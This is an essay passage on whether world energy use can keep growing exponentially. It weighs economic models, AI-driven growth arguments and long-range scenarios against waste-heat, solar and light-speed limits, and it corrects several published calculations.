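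The economists are more optimistic about growth than Murphy, but their position gives less support to Kardashev's curve. If Murphy is right, output and energy use are tied together, and continued economic growth would be a reason to expect energy use to keep growing, up to the physical limit. If the economists are right, a forecast of economic growth is little help in predicting energy use, which could level off long before it reaches that limit.

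### Energy use and accumulated output

Garrett, an atmospheric scientist, and his co-authors think energy use is tied instead to everything the world economy has ever produced. They add up world output over all of history, in 2019 dollars, and call the total W. From 1970 to 2019, W grew by a factor of 2.7 and yearly energy use by a factor of 2.8. W divided by yearly energy use stayed close to 5.50 trillion dollars per exajoule, give or take 0.21. *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2020) had found the same pattern in data from 1980 to 2017.

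They explain the growth by comparing civilization to a growing body. Past production built the roads, cities, machines and knowledge that people use today, and maintaining all of it takes energy. A snow crystal grows in a similar way, with new branches building on old ones.

If the ratio w really is constant, some surprising things follow. Since W = wE, and W grows each year by that year's output Y,

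Y = dW/dt = w × dE/dt

Output is then proportional to the yearly *increase* in energy use. To keep output at its 2019 level of about 84 trillion dollars, the world would have to increase its energy use by about 15 exajoules every year, a growth rate of 2.5%. If energy use stopped growing, real output would fall to zero, which Garrett and colleagues say would appear as hyperinflation. Such a law would be the best available argument for extrapolating energy use, because the economy could not survive without the growth.

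The evidence for a law is thin, however. W is a running total, so it changes smoothly, and energy use mostly rises smoothly too. The ratio of two such series will look constant whenever their average growth rates happen to match. The fifty annual values are therefore not independent confirmations of a law, and the match is closer to a single coincidence. It may also be ending. Energy use grew by 1.7% in 2025, well below the 2.5% that the rule requires, although one year is weak evidence.

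The longer record is a bigger problem. Hanley, in *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'*, compared the energy figures in the paper's supplement with data from Our World in Data. The supplement puts world energy use in 1800 at 124.6 exajoules, compared with 20.35 in Our World in Data. The supplement's figure can't be right, since it comes to about 4,000 watts per person, well above today's average of 2,400. For the year 1, the supplement gives 46 exajoules, which the world didn't reach until 1902. Hanley suspects that Garrett and his co-authors calculated the pre-1970 figures backwards by assuming that the ratio had always held. With the lower energy figures, the ratio falls for centuries until about 1970 and then rises slightly.

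Hanley also looked at 1980, 1981, 1982 and 2009, when world energy use fell. Inflation was high but falling in the first three years and slightly negative in the last, and real output didn't vanish in any of them. Garrett and his co-authors had already said that their rule doesn't apply from year to year, so this counts more against applying the rule to single years than against a long-run average. Hanley is wrong that the equation involves dividing by zero when energy use is flat. Y = w × dE/dt then gives zero output, and the division appears only if one solves the equation for w.

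*Summary and collation of responses to reviewers* (Hanley, 2025) reprints Garrett's comments as a reviewer of the critique, with replies. Garrett stressed that the finding covers 1970 to 2019, a period with two-thirds of all the growth in energy use, and that extending it to other times "can really only be speculation". He also criticized Hanley's own reconstruction because its estimate for the year 1 came to about 9 watts per person, when a human body alone needs about 100. And he objected to how Hanley combined different kinds of dollars in adding up past output.

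Garrett was right about the 9 watts, and Hanley raised the estimate to between 1.7 and 3.75 exajoules, or roughly 240 to 530 watts per person. But the ratio still isn't constant, because the figure for 1800 stands. Hanley also redid the calculation with Garrett's own output data, and the discrepancy remained because it comes from the energy series. In a later paper, *Toward better understanding of energy in economics* (2025), Hanley extended the output data back to 14,000 BCE and largely confirmed Garrett's curve for accumulated output, but he still found that the ratio varies. He thinks it has to, because energy per dollar is an average over hundreds of millions of firms that keep changing what they make and how.

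Garrett's defence removes the basis for a long projection. If the ratio is known to hold only from 1970 to 2019, it gives no reason to expect the same growth over the next half-century, let alone the next thousand years.

### How fast growth could continue or resume

One of the two main arguments that growth might continue at its old pace or speed up is that industry could move into space, as Kardashev expected. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry in space would have far more energy available. It would also escape the limits that heat and land area impose on the ground.

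Even with room to grow, though, energy use will grow only if people want the energy, and a population of ten billion would need to find uses for it far from Earth. Expansion into space may not even need much energy. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2025), a paper on the limits to growth by the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra, with Clément Vidal and George Profitiliotis, makes this point. In one future it considers, people have settlements as far out as Neptune and use only about a third more energy than humanity does today.

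The other argument is about labour, and it would supply the missing demand. Today, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns, because somebody has to run the machines. Proponents argue that AI able to do all human work would remove this limit. Factories could build more factories, and computers could run them. Output would then be proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy would grow at a rate of

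g = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the rate at which equipment wears out. With a quarter of output reinvested, A at one-third and 5% of equipment wearing out each year, growth is 3.3%. This is close to what the world economy already manages, so automation alone wouldn't have to change much.

The acceleration would come from research, because AI could also do the work of scientists and engineers, whose discoveries raise A. If A doubled, growth in the example would rise to nearly 12%, and the extra output could pay for still more AI researchers. Proponents see this as the return of an old feedback loop. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which led to more food and so to more people. The loop ended when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, since an economy can build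 as many machines as it can afford. Some proponents suggest that AI would cause the next of Hanson's growth modes.

Critics reply that a few tasks that machines do badly could hold back everything else, and that power stations and chip factories take years to build no matter how clever their designers are. It is also uncertain whether energy use would keep up with output. Haqq-Misra and his co-authors suggest that advanced AI might become so much more efficient that technology could keep developing without an exponentially growing energy supply.

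Even if the proponents are right, their prediction doesn't support extrapolating the past. They predict a structural break after which growth would be far faster than 2% a year, and no one could estimate the new rate from the record since 1800. Faster growth would also run into physical limits sooner.

### Ten scenarios instead of one trend

An alternative to extrapolation is to describe several possible futures in detail. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) does this for the next thousand years, to help astronomers decide what signs of alien technology to look for.

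The researchers began with basic choices about a society, such as whether resources are scarce and whether one person, a few, everyone or no one rules. They combined these with choices about technology, discarded contradictory combinations, and merged similar ones until ten worlds were left. The language model Claude drafted a description of each world, and the researchers revised it. They then worked out where people in each world live, what those people need and what they would have to build. The table shows the researchers' figures for yearly energy use, converted to terawatts.

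| Scenario | Population | Energy use | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 400 million | 1 TW | Stable |
| Restoration | 4 billion | 10 TW | Stable |
| Golden Age | 10 billion | 25 TW | Stable |
| Out of Eden | 30 billion | 60 TW | Stable |
| Ouroboros | 30 billion | 60 TW | Rises and collapses |
| Big Brother is Watching | 30 billion | 60 TW | 0.12% |
| Transhumanism | 40 billion | 100 TW | Stable |
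| Wild West | 100 billion | 250 TW | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | 200 billion | 600 TW | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | 300,000 TW | 0.98% |

Energy use is still growing after a thousand years in four of the ten scenarios, but only Deus Ex Machina comes close to Kardashev's 1% annual growth. In that scenario, sentient AI leaves the Earth, rebuilds the other planets and starts to enclose the Sun, while humans stay behind on a restored Earth. Fast growth happens in these scenarios only when machines drive it. The researchers conclude that such growth remains plausible but isn't an inherent feature of human futures.

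Haqq-Misra and colleagues call the scenarios plausible but decline to say which are more probable, so the table does not imply a 40% chance of growth. They also excluded human extinction from the start because they wanted societies that astronomers could observe.

The researchers greatly simplify the energy figures by assuming that everyone in every scenario uses 75 gigajoules a year, or about 2,400 watts, roughly the world average now. They reason that new technology might raise people's energy needs while efficiency lowers them, and they assume the two effects cancel out. All the growth in energy use in the table therefore comes from population growth. The researchers get an enormous total for the Deus Ex Machina scenario by giving each of its 200 trillion inhabitants, most of them presumably machines, the energy budget of a comfortable human.

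That assumption matters as much as the choice of scenario. Energy use per person has risen by about 0.55% a year since 1970. At that rate, it would grow about 245-fold in a thousand years. In the Golden Age scenario, the stable population of ten billion would then use about 6,000 TW instead of 25 TW.

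## Physical limits on continued growth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. This limits energy use on Earth, and the limit follows from the planet's temperature and the sunlight it absorbs, not from a fitted trend. In the Deus Ex Machina scenario, a machine civilization spread across the solar system uses 300,000 TW. Using that much energy on Earth would raise the average surface temperature to about 120°C.

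### The waste-heat limit

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight (120,000 TW) and radiates almost exactly as much back into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, in kelvins (K). The Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15°C. If S is the absorbed sunlight and k is a constant that depends on the planet's size and atmosphere,

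S = k × 288⁴

When people release additional heat P, the surface warms until outgoing radiation balances the new total:

S + P = k × T⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes k and gives the new temperature:

T = 288 × (1 + P/S)^(1/4)

Humanity's current energy use of 20 TW is about one part in 6,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so it warms the planet by only 0.012°C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* puts this waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the human-caused greenhouse effect.

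Warming the surface by 10°C would take about 17,600 TW, and bringing it to 100°C would take about 218,000 TW. Energy use that starts at 20 TW and grows at rate r would reach these levels in 6.78/r and 9.29/r years. The table gives the dates, counting from 2024.

| Growth per year | 1°C warmer | 10°C warmer | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2910 | 3380 | 3880 |
| 1% | 2470 | 2700 | 2950 |
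| 2% | 2250 | 2360 | 2490 |
| 2.3% | 2220 | 2320 | 2430 |

If energy use grows 2% a year, the first degree of warming takes more than two centuries, but the next nine take only about 120 years. Slower growth only delays the warming. Even at 0.01% a year, the surface would be 10°C warmer in about 68,000 years.

The formula assumes that the whole planet has one temperature and that clouds, ice and the atmosphere do not change. It also counts all 20 TW as new heat, although a small part comes from sunlight, wind and rivers. Excluding that part would delay the dates by less than ten years at 2% growth.

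It also assumes that all energy becomes heat, which is nearly true. Murphy names two exceptions in the comments on his Do the Math post, which applies the same physics to 2.3% growth. Some light escapes into space, and lifting building materials stores a little energy, which turns into heat when the building comes down.

The real warming would probably be greater than the formula gives. For industrial regions in 2100, *Waste Heat and Habitability* calculates 0.36°C with the formula, while climate simulations with the same heat gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. But the dates depend only on the logarithm of the heat, so if the true warming were twice as large, the 10°C date would come 36 years earlier at 2% growth and 72 years earlier at 1%.

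For the same reason, drastic countermeasures gain little time. People could offset waste heat by reflecting sunlight with particles in the atmosphere or mirrors in orbit. If they blocked all sunlight, the Earth could shed about 138,000 TW of waste heat while staying within 10°C of its present temperature. At 2% growth, that would postpone the limit by 103 years.

### Solar power

Using sunlight instead of fuel helps more, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that energy anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. That is too simple for solar panels, which are usually darker than the ground they cover and so absorb light that would have gone back into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* gives the extra heat as

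P × (A − A_p) / (1 − A_p)

Here P is the power collected, A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (about 0.3) and A_p is the share the panels reflect. Perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collect. At 2% growth, using such panels delays any given amount of warming by 60 years.

Solar panels as reflective as the planet would add no heat, but growth would still be limited by the 174,000 TW of sunlight that strikes the Earth. If the planet absorbed all of it, it would be about 27°C warmer than today. Solar power from the Earth's surface could therefore never boil the oceans, though it could still do serious damage.

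Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, compared the warming from solar power with the warming from other energy sources. They took 12°C of warming as roughly the most that people could endure worldwide. If energy use grows 2% a year, other sources would reach that limit in 2370. Solar power would reach it around 2430, with black collectors covering about 40% of the planet.

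### How long the Earth would stay habitable

*Waste Heat and Habitability*, by Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, uses the same heat balance to estimate how long any Earth-like planet could support a growing technological civilization. It starts with humanity's energy use in 1800 and applies growth of 1%, 2% and 3% a year. Its two thresholds are warming of 6°C, which an ecological modelling study found might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, and warming of 42°C, at which a planet may begin losing its water to space.

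They conclude that growth of around 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. Because that period starts in 1800, the table applies their formula from both 1800 and today.

| Growth per year | 6°C, from 1800 | 42°C, from 1800 | 6°C, from 2024 | 42°C, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 970 years | 1,180 years | 630 years | 840 years |
| 2% | 490 years | 590 years | 320 years | 420 years |
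| 3% | 330 years | 400 years | 210 years | 280 years |

At 1% growth, the estimate of 1,000 years fits the time needed to reach the ecological threshold but is somewhat short for the loss of water. Humanity's energy use is also ahead of the estimate's 1% curve, which would not have reached 20 TW until about 2140.

A second calculation in the paper appears to contain an error. It starts with a planet at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which liquid water can exist on the surface, and adds waste heat until the planet is as hot as one at the inner edge. Balbi and Lingam find that a civilization could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale. But 0.9 corresponds to 1,000 TW, which by their own formula would warm the Earth by only 0.6°C.

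Their range comes from measuring sunlight in multiples of what the Earth receives and then treating the result as watts per square metre. With consistent units, the maximum is about 1.2, and at 1% growth the civilization has roughly 1,400 years instead of fewer than 1,000. The mistake doesn't affect the table above.

Dutil and Dumas also used the wrong area to calculate their first limit, waste heat of one watt per square metre. They used the Earth's cross-section, the disc that blocks sunlight, but waste heat spreads over the whole surface, which is four times as large. Reaching the limit would therefore take about 510 TW, not 127 TW. At their 2% growth rate, this correction moves the date from about 100 years after 2010 to about 170 years after. Their later dates are unaffected.

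### Fifteen percent a year

The temperature limits are well founded, but any predicted date for reaching them is only as reliable as the assumed growth rate. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner calculated that waste heat would warm the Earth by 1°C in about 2050. He assumed growth of 7% a year. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that this rate came from western economies during an unusually strong boom. If world energy use had grown that fast since 1975, it would now be more than ten times what it is.

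In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb of MIT's business school and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin assume that AI could raise growth in energy demand to 15% a year, more than twice von Hoerner's rate. They calculate that the Earth would then reach boiling point in 67 years. At 1%, which they call the historical industrial rate, it would take a thousand years.

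The 15% is the growth of the world's data-center capacity over the last five years, and the average since 2015 is 12.7%. These figures cover all data centers, including those that run websites and store video, although Nachtrieb and Smith describe this as AI's electricity demand. Growth near 15% is believable for a few more years, since the International Energy Agency's forecast for 2030 implies almost 14%. But five years of data support a projection of about five years, by Kaplan's rule of thumb.

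A larger problem is that the 67-year calculation applies the 15% growth rate to all the energy the world uses, 633 exajoules a year or 20 TW. Data centers used about 0.05 TW in 2024. At 15% a year, they would need 40 years to reach the world's present energy use, and the Earth would reach boiling point after about 102 years. Even this assumes that a five-year trend lasts for a century, during which data centers' energy use would grow about three-million-fold.

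The computer simulation in the same paper is more careful because it uses separate growth rates, 15% for AI's demand and 2% for all other demand. The paper's figure of 67 years also depends on a starting temperature of about 255 K, which is how warm the Earth looks from space. Starting from the surface temperature of 288 K gives 62 years.

The contrast with a thousand years is also exaggerated. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves report that world energy use grew by 2.14% a year from 1964 to 2024. At that rate, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 430 years.

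Electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data could all slow AI's growth. But the basic problem is arguably exponential growth itself, whatever the rate. Estimates for fusion fuel support this argument. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply energy at today's rate of use for 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 1% a year, the deuterium would last about 1,900 years, and waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable long before the fuel ran out.

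### Moving energy use off the Earth

All these limits apply to energy used on the Earth's surface. Han and colleagues suggest moving AI data centers into orbit, where they could run on sunlight and radiate heat directly into space. If that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth, the data centers would barely warm the planet.

Energy use could keep growing in space, but the Earth would become a minor part of the economy within a few centuries of reaching its limit. If energy use on the Earth then stayed constant while the total kept growing at 2% a year, half of the total would be in space after 35 years, 90% after 115 years and 99.9% after about 350.

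In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) think it plausible that a civilization's energy use could keep growing beyond the limits of its planet. They were preparing to search other galaxies for waste heat, so they needed a reason to expect civilizations that use enormous amounts of energy. They agree that energy use on Earth must peak within a few centuries if nothing else stops its growth first. But they argue that life expands until something checks it, and that an intelligent species can use energy to overcome other shortages, as people do when they desalinate seawater. In their view, a species that can travel through space can then get more energy there.

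They also reject the idea that a society's decision to stop growing would guarantee an end to growth, since a single group that chose otherwise could keep expanding. They use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that every culture of a species will make the same choice forever.

That justifies searching the sky, but it does little to support a projection for humanity. A small group that left to settle another star might eventually have many descendants, but they wouldn't keep world energy use growing at 2% in the meantime.

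Haqq-Misra and colleagues treat Kardashev's types as points on a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilization could collect within a given distance. They draw a line from the Earth to the observable universe and get

maximum energy per year ≈ 10^13.4 × R^1.5

with energy in joules and the radius R in metres. Doubling the radius multiplies the available energy by only 2.8, partly because so much of space is empty.

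The line is too rough to be a strict limit. A shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun could capture the Sun's entire output, which is thousands of times more than the formula allows at that radius. But the principle behind the line is sound, since nobody can collect more starlight than the stars within reach give off. All ten of the thousand-year scenarios fall below the line.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues also consider civilizations that exceed the luminosity limit by consuming stars as fuel. These civilizations would still face a limit set by mass, because a given mass contains a fixed amount of energy, E = mc². Converting the whole Sun into usable energy would supply power equal to its present output for 14 trillion years. If energy use began at that level and grew by 2% a year, the Sun would last about 1,300 years.

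### The speed of light

Other stars would provide more energy, but nobody can reach them faster than light. A civilization expanding in all directions at a constant speed fills a sphere whose radius is proportional to time, t. The volume of the sphere, and roughly the number of stars in it, grows as t³. The percentage growth rate of t³ is

3/t

so the number of stars grows by 3% a year after a century of expansion, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. Any constant growth rate eventually exceeds this.

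A civilization could put off the problem by starting slowly and speeding up. For energy use to grow at a rate r, the volume must grow at r and the radius at r/3. At radius R, the frontier moves outward at rR/3, which equals the speed of light c when

R = 3c/r

At 1% growth, this happens 300 light-years from home. Nachtrieb and Smith make the same calculation for energy and get about 4,400 years.

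The table extends this calculation to other growth rates. It uses a density of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, taken from *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011), and makes the generous assumption that every star is as bright as the Sun. The last column gives the time until energy use would exceed the combined output of all the stars within reach if expansion at the speed of light had begun in 2024.

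| Growth per year | Radius where the frontier reaches light speed | Time until then | Time if expansion at light speed began in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 light-years | 9,100 years | 10,900 years |
| 1% | 300 light-years | 4,400 years | 5,200 years |
| 2% | 150 light-years | 2,100 years | 2,500 years |
| 2.3% | 130 light-years | 1,800 years | 2,200 years |

Slower ships make surprisingly little difference to the date. Wiley reworks a 2002 calculation by Colin McInnes, who called the limiting sphere a "light cage". McInnes assumed that a sphere the size of the Earth grows in volume by 1% a year and found that its surface would reach light speed after 8,000 years. The wait is longer than in the table because the sphere spends most of that time crossing the empty space before the nearest stars. With a more realistic top speed of 5% of light speed, Wiley gets 7,000 years, when the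 sphere is only 15 light-years in radius and contains 52 stars besides the Sun.

The speed of light also rules out the published dates for using a whole galaxy's energy, which are all less than 6,000 years away. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a signal sent today would have reached only a small part of it by then. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate a date of 4030 from 2.6% growth, but describe this result as not physically reasonable.

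Wright and colleagues estimate that a civilization with slow ships would need at most 100 million to a billion years to settle the galaxy. Increasing its energy use from the output of one star to that of 100 billion stars in 100 million years would take average growth of 0.000025% a year. Such growth could make a civilization enormous, but it is far slower than the industrial trend.

Beyond about 1,000 light-years, the galaxy's flat shape slows growth further, because the number of stars within reach rises only with the square of the distance. Much further out, the accelerating expansion of the universe carries galaxies away too fast for anyone to reach. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) puts the radius of the region humanity's descendants could ever use at no more than 10 billion light-years, if the acceleration continues at its present rate.

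### What happens at a limit

McInnes thought that a civilization reaching the light cage would collapse unless it had already brought its growth under control. Wright and colleagues see no reason why collapse should be inevitable, because growth could slow down instead. They add that societies around different stars would be too far apart to share one economy, so one society's collapse need not cause others. Wiley similarly argues that a few hundred migrants arriving every few decades could hardly overwhelm a whole solar system. These objections are convincing, but they only support continued expansion at an ever lower percentage rate, not exponential growth.

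Energy use therefore cannot grow by a constant percentage forever, but physics is little help in predicting what will happen instead. The ceiling on Earth is about 10,000 TW, or 500 times present use. Energy use could level off next year or grow at 2% a year for another three centuries without breaking any physical law. It could also follow Gurovich's straight line, which would take about 72,000 years to warm the planet by 10°C.
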